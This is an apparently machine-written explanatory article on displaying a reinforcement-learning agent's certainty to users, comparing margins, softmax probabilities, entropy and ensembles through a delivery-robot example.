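# Showing users how certain a reinforcement-learning agent was of its action

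## What it means for an agent to be certain of an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and earns a numerical score, and over many repetitions the agent learns to choose actions that raise its total score. Researchers have used the method for board and video games, driving, and choosing treatments in intensive care. People often work alongside such an agent or are responsible for what it does, and they usually see one action at a time, such as "turn left" or "give this dose". They cannot tell from the action alone whether it was clearly the best one available or only slightly better than another. Designers can show this with a *certainty cue*, such as a number, a bar, a colour, a sentence or a list of alternatives. They first have to decide what "certain"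 means, because the word has at least three meanings, and users should respond differently to each.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel has stopped at a junction. Its *state* is the description of the situation that it bases its choice on: its position, the delivery address and the remaining battery charge. Its possible *actions* are turning left and turning right. At every step it receives a *reward*, a number that its designers fixed in advance to express what they want from it. In this example, they chose 20 points for delivering the parcel and minus 1 for each minute on the road. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

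The next reward is no guide at the junction. Either turn costs one point in the first minute, and the 20 points come only at the customer's door. What the agent has to compare is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on. Many agents also discount, which means that they multiply each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with the discount factor γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1.0 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A small difference between two valuations can therefore reflect a delay that a customer would notice.

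A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes a given action now and then follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected value of G, given state s and action a. Q-learning, a widely used method, builds these estimates from experience. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, then moves its old estimate towards that sum. If the left route takes 8 minutes, the right route takes 17, and there is no discounting, the robot should end up with Q-values of 12 for left and 3 for right.

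A Q-value is an estimate, so it can be wrong. Because it estimates an average, it also leaves out how widely the results vary around that average.

### What the chosen action conceals

After training, an agent of this kind usually acts *greedily*, meaning it takes the action with the highest Q-value. If turning left has a Q-value of 12, the robot turns left at the same speed and without pausing whether the alternative has a Q-value of 3 or 11.9, so someone watching can't tell the two situations apart.

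Randomness in the robot's behaviour may not show how certain it was. During training, agents often follow an *epsilon-greedy* rule, which usually takes the top-valued action but sometimes picks one at random. *Reinforcement Learning* tabulates this rule for two actions, with a random pick 10% of the time. The better action has a 95% probability when the estimated values are 1.00 and 9.00, and the same probability when they are 4.90 and 5.10. An interface that showed this 95% as the agent's certainty would be reporting a setting that the designers chose for exploration.

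Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that a person can compare an agent's Q-values to see how far it ranks one action above another, but that the values give no insight into the costs and benefits behind the ranking. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) similarly note that trained agents in general retain the ranking but not the reasons for it. A tool can therefore show how certain an agent was of an action without explaining why.

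### Three meanings of "certain"

Someone who asks whether the robot is certain about turning left may want to know whether turning right was nearly as good, whether the robot's estimates are correct, or whether the outcome of the trip depends on luck. The difference between these questions is easiest to see in cases where the answer to one changes and the answers to the other two stay the same.

**Closeness of the choice** is how near the agent's value for the second-best action is to its value for the chosen one. Suppose the robot can go left or right around a market square. It has driven both routes hundreds of times, so its value estimates are reliable, and the journey times hardly vary, so luck plays little part. Its Q-values are 12 and 11.9 because both routes are good and nearly equal in value.

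**Estimate uncertainty**, which the technical literature calls *epistemic* uncertainty, is doubt about whether the valuations are right. More training or data could reduce it. Suppose now that the left turn leads into an underpass that opened this morning. The robot values the left turn at 12 and the familiar road on the right at 3, which is a wide margin. But it has never used this underpass, so the 12 is close to a guess, carried over from other underpasses that looked similar. Chance isn't involved, because the underpass either has steps at the far end or it doesn't, and a single trip would show which.

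**Outcome uncertainty** comes from chance in the environment, so more training doesn't remove it (the literature calls it *aleatoric* uncertainty). This time the left turn crosses a lifting bridge. The trip takes 6 minutes when the bridge is down and 16 when it is up, and it is up one time in five. The average is 8 minutes, which gives a Q-value of 12. The right turn is a 17-minute detour with a Q-value of 3. After thousands of crossings, the robot's estimate of the odds is very accurate. Left is clearly the better choice because even the slow crossing is faster than the detour, but nobody can tell the customer in advance how long the trip will take.

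The underpass and the bridge produce identical Q-values, 12 and 3, so a display of Q-values alone could distinguish the market square from the other two cases but could not distinguish the underpass from the bridge. A standard *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values, has this limitation. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that it outputs one average value per action with no estimate of uncertainty. Methods for adding such an estimate exist, but a developer has to build them in.

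The same distinction arises in driving. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) describes a car approaching an intersection where buildings or other obstacles block the view. Uncertainty about whether and when another vehicle will emerge is outcome uncertainty. If the car was trained only on normal traffic and now meets a speeding driver or an accident, it faces estimate uncertainty. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) uses the weather as its example. Temperatures in London vary within any season, and a good model of the season allows for that. But a change of climate can bring temperatures that do not fit the model at all, which calls the model itself into question.

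### Where the meanings run together

Writers on explainable reinforcement learning do not always distinguish closeness from estimate uncertainty. Sequeira and Gervasio propose "execution certainty", which counts a situation as uncertain when the agent spreads its choices evenly over many actions. They read such a spread as an opportunity to ask a user for help, or as a sign that the agent needs more training. That reading is reasonable in their example, a combat game in which the agent meets a larger enemy force than it met in training. It fails for the robot at the market square, which goes left half the time and right half the time because the two sides are equal, and so needs neither help nor training. An even spread is evidence of closeness, but whether it is also evidence of estimate uncertainty depends on how much the agent has learned about that situation.

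Estimate and outcome uncertainty can also occur together. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes cases where an agent is unsure of the odds of a chance event. A robot that has crossed the bridge three times and found it up once cannot tell whether it is up on one trip in three or one in twenty. More crossings would reveal the odds, but the robot still could not be sure whether the bridge would be up on the next trip. This combination can also interfere with learning. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) gives the example of an environment with random traps and unexplored shortcuts, where an agent that does not account for the traps' randomness may neglect the shortcuts and never learn their value.

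What counts as luck also depends on what the agent can observe. If the harbour office publishes a timetable for the bridge, its openings are not a matter of chance for a robot that has the timetable, but they are for a robot without it, however much that robot practises. *EXPOSURE* (2026) starts from the observation that an agent that explains only its expected return cannot show whether its uncertainty comes from features it does not see or from randomness in the environment. The difference matters a great deal to a tool builder, who can remedy the first kind of uncertainty by giving the agent (or the user) the missing information.

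The effect of errors in an agent's value estimates depends on the gap in value between its two best actions. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that when the gap is small, the agent is more likely to confuse the two actions but loses little by doing so, and when the gap is large, it would lose a lot but is less likely to make the mistake. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) finds the main problem where the gap is about the size of the estimation error, because neither the chance of a mistake nor the resulting loss is small. It also warns that errors can spread from one state's valuation to another's and make a clearly inferior action look best.

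This argument is less reassuring for a user than for a theorist because it concerns the true gap between the actions' values, and an interface can only show the estimated gap. For example, an agent might estimate a value of 12 for going left through a new underpass and 11.9 for going right along a familiar road. The interface would show a near tie, but if the underpass turns out to have steps, the road is actually much better.

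### What the user needs each answer for

When two actions score almost equally, the user's own preference can decide between them, because the reward never contains everything that people care about. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) argues for showing near-equivalent treatments for this reason. Agents for intensive care often learn from survival alone, because it is a clear goal and easy to measure. Two doses of a drug may then score about the same although the larger one risks severe side effects, or a patient may prefer the less invasive of two treatments that are likely to turn out alike. A clinician who sees only one recommendation has no occasion to consider such differences, or the cost and availability of equipment. Similarly, the operator at the market square may know that a school lets out on the left-hand side at three o'clock, which the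 reward does not take into account.

A wide margin is only a margin in reward, so a user who cares about something outside the reward may still have good grounds to object.

When estimate uncertainty is high, the agent's ranking of actions may be wrong, so the user should check its choice or take over. To check, the user should look for evidence that the agent lacks, for example by looking at a camera, calling someone on site or getting a second opinion. If that is impossible, a safe fallback makes sense. Hoel and colleagues give their driving agent a predefined backup policy for such moments, and they note that developers can later use the same signal to find the situations in which the agent needs more training. Choosing by personal preference would be a poor response, since the user cannot know what the alternatives are worth either.

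Outcome uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a bad result. At the lifting bridge, checking the robot's numbers would help little, and a person who took the controls would find the bridge up just as often. It is more useful to tell the customer that the parcel may be ten minutes late. Sometimes the user can also choose a less risky action. A Q-value is an average, so a steady result and a gamble with the same mean have the same Q-value, even though many people would not value them equally. If the detour took 9 minutes every time, its Q-value would be 11, slightly worse than the bridge's, but an operator carrying something urgent might well prefer it. Hoel and colleagues let the car give up some speed for less risk in this way, and their backup policy can also step in for outcome uncertainty, provided a sensible backup exists.

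A user who sees only a single figure for certainty, such as 60%, has to guess which of these responses is appropriate. They may waste time checking at the market square and accept a guess without question at the underpass.

### Agents that put out probabilities instead of values

The robot described so far learns Q-values and uses them to choose its actions, but many agents work differently. A *policy-based* agent learns the policy directly. It takes in the state and outputs an *action probability* for each action, such as 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, and training adjusts those probabilities to raise the return. Other agents learn both a policy and some form of value. The developers' choice among these methods determines what information a certainty cue can use, and the classification in *Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the common methods differ.

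| Method | What the agent learns | What a tool can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-values | A value for every action |
| REINFORCE | Action probabilities | Probabilities only |
| A2C | Action probabilities and the value of the state | Probabilities, and how good the situation is overall |
| PPO | Action probabilities and advantages | Probabilities, and estimates of how far an action beats the policy's average |
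| DDPG | One action per state, and Q-values | The action, and values to compare it with |
| Soft actor-critic | Action probabilities and Q-values | Both |

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are policy-based agents. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the text so far as the state, each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the model's predicted distribution over tokens as the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that value-based methods are awkward to apply to such a model because its output is a policy.

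An action probability has no fixed meaning in terms of the three questions, even though it is easy to display as a measure of certainty. A split of 0.55 to 0.45 may come from a near tie, from training that stopped too early, or from randomness that the designers wanted for exploration. A value near 1 does not reliably indicate that the agent's choice is right, either. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work proving that PPO- and A2C-type policies with standard neural networks become overconfident on extreme inputs. A robot with such a policy could assign a probability of 0.99 to a left turn in a situation very unlike any in its training.

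## Computing how close the choice was

If an agent learns Q-values, a tool can use them to compute how close a choice was. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same decisions in opposite orders. Three states of the delivery robot show how. In each state, the robot can take four routes, and the table lists their Q-values from best to worst. We assume for now that all twelve values are accurate.

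| State | Best route | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

In A, two routes are nearly equal and the other two are poor. In B, one route clearly beats the rest. In C, it hardly matters which route the robot takes.

### Differences between Q-values

The **margin** is the Q-value of the best action minus the Q-value of the second best. It is 0.2 in A, 4.0 in B and 0.1 in C. Researchers usually call it the *action gap*, as Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) do in *Increasing the Action Gap*. It is the agent's estimate of the reward it would lose if someone made it take the second-best action. The robot loses one point per minute on the road, so this loss is equivalent to about 12 seconds of travel in A, four minutes in B and 6 seconds in C.

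The margin depends only on the top two options. A and C have similar margins, but an operator who picked a route at random would lose at most 18 seconds in C and would have an even chance of losing six or eight minutes in A.

**Best minus worst** shows how much depends on the choice. It is 8 in A, 8 in B and 0.3 in C. Methods for finding critical states use similar measures for this reason. But the difference ignores all the values between the best and the worst, so it cannot distinguish A from B. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, a toolkit for analysing trained agents, call this difference "riskiness". For agents that output action probabilities, they instead use the top probability minus the second. This measures how close the top two actions are, so a tool that reports "riskiness" would treat A and B as the same for one kind of agent and as very different for another.

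The **range-scaled margin** divides the margin by best minus worst, which gives 0.025 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.33 for C. It has no units, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged, and it always falls between 0 and 1, so it is easy to show on a bar. Its drawback is that it makes C look like a fairly clear choice, with a score 13 times that of A, because the range in C is so small that a difference of six seconds is a third of it.

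The worst action also has too much influence on this figure. If B had a fifth route, down a flight of steps, with a Q-value of −90, the range would grow from 8 to 100 and the score would drop from 0.5 to 0.04. Yet nobody would consider the steps, and the best route would still be four minutes faster than the next. With only two actions, the second best is also the worst, so the score is always 1. The market square, with Q-values of 12 and 11.9, would look as clear-cut as the lifting bridge, with 12 and 3.

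A fixed range for the whole task avoids most of this problem. *IxDRL* scales its state values in a similar way, using the lowest and highest values across all recorded runs. If the range for the robot's task is 8, the scaled margins become 0.025, 0.5 and 0.0125, and C is again the closest choice.

These differences don't depend on how good the options are overall. If every Q-value in A were 100 points lower, all three figures would stay the same, and a robot with four terrible routes would look just like one with two good ones. A tool that needs to show how good the options are must also display the value of the state.

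### What else changes a margin

The robot's margins convert into minutes only because its designers equated one minute with one point. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares three reward functions for a task with a goal. The first rewards the agent for reaching the goal, the second penalizes it for every step, and the third does both. At a discount factor of 0.95, the action gaps are roughly 0.0024, 0.0485 and 0.0509. All three functions express the same aim, but the gap is about twenty times larger under the second and third than under the first. A tool that treated every margin below 0.01 as a near tie would therefore report a near tie under the first function but not under the other two.

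Margins also shrink when an agent makes decisions more often. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove that the differences between Q-values approach zero as the time step gets shorter. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second matters little, because the agent can correct it at the next step. If the margin of 4.0 in B came from a robot that decides once a second, a robot deciding 50 times a second would have a margin of about 0.08 in the same situation, smaller than the one in A. Tallec and colleagues train their agent on differences divided by the time step, and a tool can divide margins the same way before comparing agents that run at different speeds.

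Bellemare and colleagues use the example of an agent offered an endless supply of cake to illustrate a further problem. Eating a slice earns one point but carries a 50% chance of moving the agent to a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε, which is the action gap. However, ε is the loss from eating one slice and abstaining ever after. An agent that ate at every opportunity would lose ε/(1 − γ/2), which is about twice as much when γ is 0.99. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises the same objection in general terms, that the action gap is the loss from departing from the best action just once. The action gap is therefore the right figure for an operator who overrides the robot once, but it can understate the loss from a standing order to avoid a street.

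The margin also depends on the training method. Bellemare and colleagues changed the learning rule so that, whenever an action leaves the agent in the same state, the rule computes its Q-value as if the agent will repeat the action. In the cake example, this raises the gap from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2) while abstaining remains the best action. They widened the gap to protect the ranking against errors in the Q-values. For a certainty cue, a margin of 0.2 from an agent trained this way is therefore a different quantity from the same margin from an ordinary Q-learning agent.

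### Turning Q-values into probabilities

Most people find a percentage easier to read than a difference in reward, and the usual way to get one is the **softmax** formula:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature. In state A with τ at 1, subtracting 10 from every Q-value leaves 0, −0.2, −6 and −8. This doesn't change the result, because only the differences between Q-values matter. The exponentials are 1, 0.819, 0.0025 and 0.0003, which add to 1.822. The best route gets 1/1.822, or 55%, and the second gets 45%. The same calculation gives the best route 98% in state B and 29% in state C.

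These figures match intuition well, with an almost even split in A, a clear winner in B and a four-way tie in C, but the match depends on the temperature. The table shows the probability of the best route at three temperatures, using the same Q-values.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 100% | 86% |
| 1 | 55% | 98% | 29% |
| 10 | 34% | 37% | 25% |

At a temperature of 10, the clear choice in B looks doubtful and barely differs from the near tie in A. At 0.05, the near tie in A looks as certain as the clear choice in B did at 1. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) explains that the formula picks the maximum when the temperature is near zero and gives almost equal probabilities to every option when it is high.

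The odds of choosing action a over action b are exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a higher temperature, it takes a larger difference in reward to produce the same odds. A margin of 0.2 at a temperature of 0.05 and a margin of 4 at a temperature of 1 both give odds of about 55 to 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the odds as dividing the temperature by ten.

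Theory does not supply a correct setting. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives softmax from conditions on how an agent ought to choose, such as the condition that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values. With three or more actions, these conditions rule out every other formula, yet any positive temperature satisfies them. (The notation is a trap here. Pitis writes β for 1/τ, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio in their 2020 work write β for the temperature itself.)

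A tool builder therefore has to choose the temperature, and it is best to base it on a difference that users care about. If a saving of two minutes should appear as odds of nine to one, the temperature has to be 2/ln 9, or about 0.9. It should then stay the same in every state. Reusing the training temperature is risky because the developers chose it to control exploration.

The percentage also needs careful labelling. A greedy agent takes the best route in A every time, so 55% is neither how often it takes that route nor the probability that the route is the right one.

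### Entropy

The top probability leaves out how the rest is distributed. **Entropy** summarises the whole distribution:

H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of actions puts it on a scale from 0, where one action has all the probability, to 1, where all actions are equally likely. At a temperature of 1, this normalised entropy is 0.50 in A, 0.08 in B and almost exactly 1 in C. The exponential of H is often easier to explain because it behaves like a count of the plausible actions: 2.0 in A, 1.1 in B and 4.0 in C. Unlike the margin, this count distinguishes a two-way tie from a four-way tie.

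Entropy has the same temperature problem, in a worse form. At a temperature of 10, the normalised entropy is 0.96 for A and 0.97 for B, so B, the clear choice, now has the higher entropy, whereas the top probability still put the two in the right order. This happens because most of the probability in A is on two routes, while the three inferior routes in B have fairly similar probabilities. That evenness raises B's entropy even though nobody would want any of the three.

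The number of actions distorts the normalised figure as well. An even split between two actions scores 0.50 if the agent has four actions and 0.25 if it has sixteen, so adding useless actions makes a tie look more certain.

An agent can also have low entropy and be wrong. *Seek Before You Move* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar action entropy on successful and failed stretches of route in three navigation models.

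### Probabilities that come straight from the agent

A policy-based agent gives the tool a figure such as 55% directly, and the builder can't recalculate it at a more suitable temperature. Two things can lower that figure even when the agent has no real uncertainty about the choice.

Many training methods pay the agent for being unpredictable. In the version that Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use, the agent maximises the expected value of

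Σ γᵗ (reward at step t + α × entropy of the policy at step t)

where the weight α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. An agent trained this way learns to act randomly where the action makes little difference and purposefully where it makes a large one. That sounds like just what a certainty cue needs, but α decides what counts as a large difference. For a given set of Q-values, the policy that maximises average value plus α times entropy is softmax with a temperature of α, as the theorem in Pitis confirms. With α at 10, an agent that knew the exact value of every route in B would still take the best one only 37% of the time.

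The randomness bonus also enters the Q-values of agents such as soft actor-critic. Suppose two equally long streets lead to states B and C, and the best route onward is worth 10 from either state. An ordinary Q-learning agent without discounting would rate the streets equally. An agent with a randomness bonus at α = 1 also counts the bonuses it expects from later choices, so it values B at 10.02 and C at 11.24. A tool that subtracted this agent's Q-values would report a margin of 1.2, even though the expected reward is the same for both streets.

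Huang and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic and found Q-values more reliable than the policy's entropy for identifying the states where the action matters. Soft actor-critic gives the policy a bonus for higher entropy, and a policy can earn that bonus through quirks of its environment, such as action clipping. If a motor treats every command above its limit as the limit, the policy can vary its commands above that limit, which raises its entropy without changing how the robot moves.

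### Near-duplicate actions

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second cause with a choice between going left and going right. If both are equally good, softmax gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two more routes on the right that closely resemble the first gives each of the four routes 25%. The probability of going left has halved, although the left-hand route is as good as before.

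To model people's choices, Bobu and colleagues ran an online study in 2020 in which participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. When a separate group had two extra paths on the right, 41% went left, compared with the 23% that softmax predicted. The study did not test how people interpret certainty cues, but the result suggests that they see several similar routes as more or less one option. A certainty percentage that drops when a copy of an option is added is therefore likely to mislead them.

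A duplicate of the best action is even more misleading. Suppose the robot in B could take its best route in either of two lanes, each worth 10.0. At a temperature of 1, the top probability falls from 98% to 49%, and the margin falls from 4.0 to zero. Both figures are correct for the agent's list of actions, but a user who thinks in routes would read them as serious uncertainty about which route to take.

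When an agent's actions are continuous, the margin between its best action and the next best is practically zero in every state. A steering angle of 10 degrees, for example, has almost the same value as one of 10.01 degrees. A tool has to divide the range of actions into steps before computing the margin, and the result depends on how wide the steps are.

The remedy is to merge duplicate actions before computing anything. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) presents a way to find them, developed to improve exploration. A model is trained to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after a step. If outcomes do not involve chance, two actions are redundant when the model cannot rule out either of them. The method does not need a simulation of the environment, so a tool builder could use it. People should still check the groups,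 because an operator may care about the choice of lane even if the agent's rewards do not reflect it.

Once the groups are known, it is better to keep one action from each and rescale the remaining probabilities to 100%. Adding up the probabilities within each group is wrong because it favours groups with more actions. In the left-right example, it would give the right-hand side 75%, a strong preference that the values do not support. Baram and colleagues show that training can build in the same bias. An agent rewarded only for action entropy, with three actions of which two lead to the same place, goes to that place two-thirds of the time. Keeping one action per group returns left and right to 50% each, and the best route in B to 98%. This works because removing an action from a softmax policy leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so it is only approximate for policies of another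 form. With Q-values, the tool can keep the highest value in each group and compute the margin from those.

### Execution certainty

Sequeira and Gervasio's execution certainty, from their work of 2020, is based on what the agent has done in the past. For each state s, the tool counts how often the agent was there, n(s), and how often it took each action, n(s, a). It then computes the *evenness* of those frequencies:

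ξ(s) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N, where p(a) = n(s, a)/n(s)

N is the number of actions. The formula is normalised entropy, computed from observed frequencies instead of the policy's probabilities, so ξ is 0 if the agent always took the same action.

The result depends heavily on which period the counts cover. Sequeira and Gervasio applied the measure to agents playing *Frogger*, a video game in which the player moves a frog across a road and a river. Their counts covered 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games. During training, the temperature fell from about 20 to 0.05. Two of their three agents also started with a Q-value of 5,000 for every action, which encourages an agent to try every action before settling on one. They included the training games because these preserve a record of the situations that were hard to learn.

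The record of past choices can be misleading about a present decision. Suppose the robot has been in state B 1,000 times. It tried each route 100 times while learning and took the best one on the other 600 visits. The frequencies are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and ξ is 0.68, so the choice looks uncertain even though the margin is 4.0. Suppose also that the robot first reached state A after training, at a temperature of 0.05, and took the best route on 980 of 1,000 visits and the second best on the other 20. There ξ is 0.07, so the choice looks very certain even though the margin is only 0.2. The early experiments would not affect the margin, because it depends only on the agent's current valuations.

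Counts also require the agent to meet the same state repeatedly. This is realistic in this version of *Frogger*, where a state is what the frog can see in four directions, but a robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice. Sequeira and Gervasio noted in 2020 that one could use the policy itself or normalised Q-values instead. For *IxDRL*, which handles agents built on neural networks, they switched to the policy's current probabilities. Their newer measure, "confidence", is 1 minus twice the normalised entropy, so it runs from −1 to 1. At a temperature of 1, it is −0.01 in A, 0.84 in B and −0.99 in C. Past exploration no longer affects the measure directly, but the temperature, the randomness bonus and duplicate actions do.

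### Which measure answers which question

For an agent with ordinary Q-values, the margin and the difference between the best and worst values are together enough to distinguish the three states. They are 0.2 and 8 in A, 4.0 and 8 in B, and 0.1 and 0.3 in C. Both are in units of reward, which a builder can often convert into something users know, such as minutes. The probabilities and entropies in the table are for a temperature of 1.

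| Question | Measure | A | B | C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to take the second-best action once? | Margin | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | Changes with the reward design, time step and training method |
| How much could a bad choice cost? | Best minus worst | 8 | 8 | 0.3 | Cannot tell a near tie from a clear choice |
| How large is the margin compared with the spread of values in this state? | Range-scaled margin | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Looks large where all actions are alike, and is always 1 with two actions |
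| How strongly does the policy favour its top action? | Action probability | 55% | 98% | 29% | Depends on the temperature, randomness bonus and duplicates |
| Over how many actions does the policy spread its choices? | Normalised entropy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 | As for action probability, and also counts actions nobody would want |
| How varied were the agent's past actions in this state? | Execution certainty (ξ) | Depends on history | Depends on history | Depends on history | Can include early exploration, and needs repeated visits |

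## Checking that the number can be trusted

The robot's margin of 4.0 in state B is the difference between two estimates, 10.0 and 6.0, and either could be wrong. The obvious cause is lack of experience, as with the underpass that opened this morning, but a wide margin can also be wrong in a state the agent has visited often.

The reported margin can mislead partly because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so it is more likely to choose an action whose estimate is too high. Suppose two routes are both worth exactly 8, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Half the time the errors go in opposite directions, so the estimates are 10 and 6, and the tool reports a margin of 4.0 between two equally good routes.

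The result also depends on when training stopped. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each training step on a small batch of examples also changes a network's outputs for states outside that batch, an effect known as churn. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) that in a typical DQN set-up for learning Atari video games, a handful of updates changed the top-valued action in a large fraction of states. If the developer had stopped training slightly earlier, the robot might therefore have preferred another route in B. A developer can check for this with little effort by loading a few saved copies from late in training and comparing their rankings, although copies with nearly the same history can easily share a mistake.

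### Comparing several networks

A stronger check uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Each network starts from different random weights and often learns from a different sample of the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such networks give similar Q-values where data are rich and different Q-values where data are scarce. Their disagreement therefore roughly measures how uncertain the estimate is.

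To check a margin, the tool averages the Q-values across the networks and notes which two routes come first and second. It then subtracts the second route's value from the first's within each network. Five networks might give these results for the robot:

| State | Margin in each network | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| B | 9, 7, 4, 1, −1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

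The mean margin in B is twenty times the one in A, but it is less trustworthy. Its standard deviation is as large as the margin, and one network ranks the routes in the opposite order. In A, all five networks show a near tie.

The tool needs to subtract the values of the same two actions within each network before it measures the spread. If it took each network's own best value minus its own second best, no margin could be negative, and the reversal in B would show up as +1. Measuring the spread of each Q-value separately would also be misleading. In A, the networks' values for the best route might be 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, and for the second 6.9, 8.8, 9.8, 10.8 and 12.7. The values for each route span about six points, but the difference between the routes only ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) preserves these differences by treating the ensemble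 as a distribution over whole lists of Q-values, with one value per action in each list.

If each network predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single average, the ensemble can also separate estimate uncertainty from outcome uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) splits the total variance into the variance between the networks' predictions, which measures estimate uncertainty, and the variance within their averaged distribution, which measures outcome uncertainty. For the new underpass, five networks might each predict one definite return: 15, 14, 12, 10 and 9. The variance between them is 5.2, and the averaged prediction has no spread. For the lifting bridge, all five might predict a return of 14 with 80% probability and 4 with 20%. The variance between their predictions is 0, but the outcome variance is 16. The Q-value is 12 in both cases.

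Researchers dispute how well the spread of an ensemble measures uncertainty. *UNIQ* (2026) cites experiments in which networks agreed on familiar inputs and disagreed on unfamiliar ones, but it notes that the size of the spread depends on the task, so a spread of 4 in one task is not comparable with a spread of 4 in another. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes a more damaging mathematical argument. Where training fully determines what the networks learn, they converge, and their disagreement falls below the real uncertainty. Where it doesn't, the disagreement reflects the random starting weights, so doubling the scale of those weights would double the spread even if the data stayed the same. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* also warns that random starting weights do not guarantee diversity among the networks.

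A reversal like the one in B still shows that the training experience did not settle which action was better, since networks with much the same experience ranked the actions differently. Agreement is weaker evidence that the experience did settle it. If every underpass in the training data was free of steps, all five networks may value the new underpass highly even if it has steps.

Ensembles also take computing time. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) reduce it for a simulated car by using one shared network with several output heads, each of which learns from a different subset of the stored experience. They average the heads' disagreement over all actions to decide when the car should ask an expert program for advice. That average is a poor check on a margin, because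 it would rise even if the heads disagreed only about the robot's worst route.

Developers can check whether the spread reflects their own agent's uncertainty by comparing it with the agent's actual errors. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) makes this comparison in a simulated task with a pole on a cart, measuring errors against the returns of completed runs. How well the predicted uncertainty matched the real error depended heavily on the networks' initial spread.

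### Running both actions in simulation

The most direct test of a margin is to try both actions. The developer copies the simulator's state at the moment of the decision, makes the robot take its best route, lets it follow its policy to the end and adds up the rewards. The developer then restores the copy and repeats the run with the second-best route. Each route's average return over many runs is what its Q-value estimates, if the runs use the same policy and discounting as the Q-value.

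Returns vary from run to run, so small gaps take many runs to detect. If the returns have a standard deviation of σ and each action gets n runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). A gap of d stands two standard errors from zero when

n = 8σ²/d²

With a standard deviation of 5, detecting the gap of 0.2 in A takes about 5,000 runs per action, while detecting the gap of 4.0 in B takes about 13. These estimates are optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly 0.2, the measured gap will fall short of two standard errors in about half of all tests with 5,000 runs per action. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors in A takes about 10,000 runs per action.

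An operator usually needs to know only that the difference between two nearly equal routes is small, which takes far fewer runs than finding out which is better. With 800 runs per action, the standard error is 0.25 minutes. If the measured gap is 0.2 minutes, the true gap is probably between −0.3 and 0.7 minutes, so the wrong choice would add at most about 42 seconds.

A developer can reduce the number of runs further by exposing both routes to the same random events in each pair of runs, for instance by having the bridge open at the same times. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs 500 runs instead of 5,000.

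Wang and colleagues use paired runs of this kind to train their navigation agent. Whenever the agent chooses to look around before moving, they copy the simulator, the record of past observations and the model's context, and run a second branch in which the agent moves immediately. They stop both branches after a fixed number of moves and compare progress towards the goal. By the end of training, looking around changed the next move and led to more progress in 55.9% of the cases where the agent chose it. Short branches take little compute, but they miss later consequences.

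Simulation cannot reveal an error that is also in the simulator. If the map leaves out the steps in the underpass, 5,000 simulated robots will drive through it without trouble.

### Calibration

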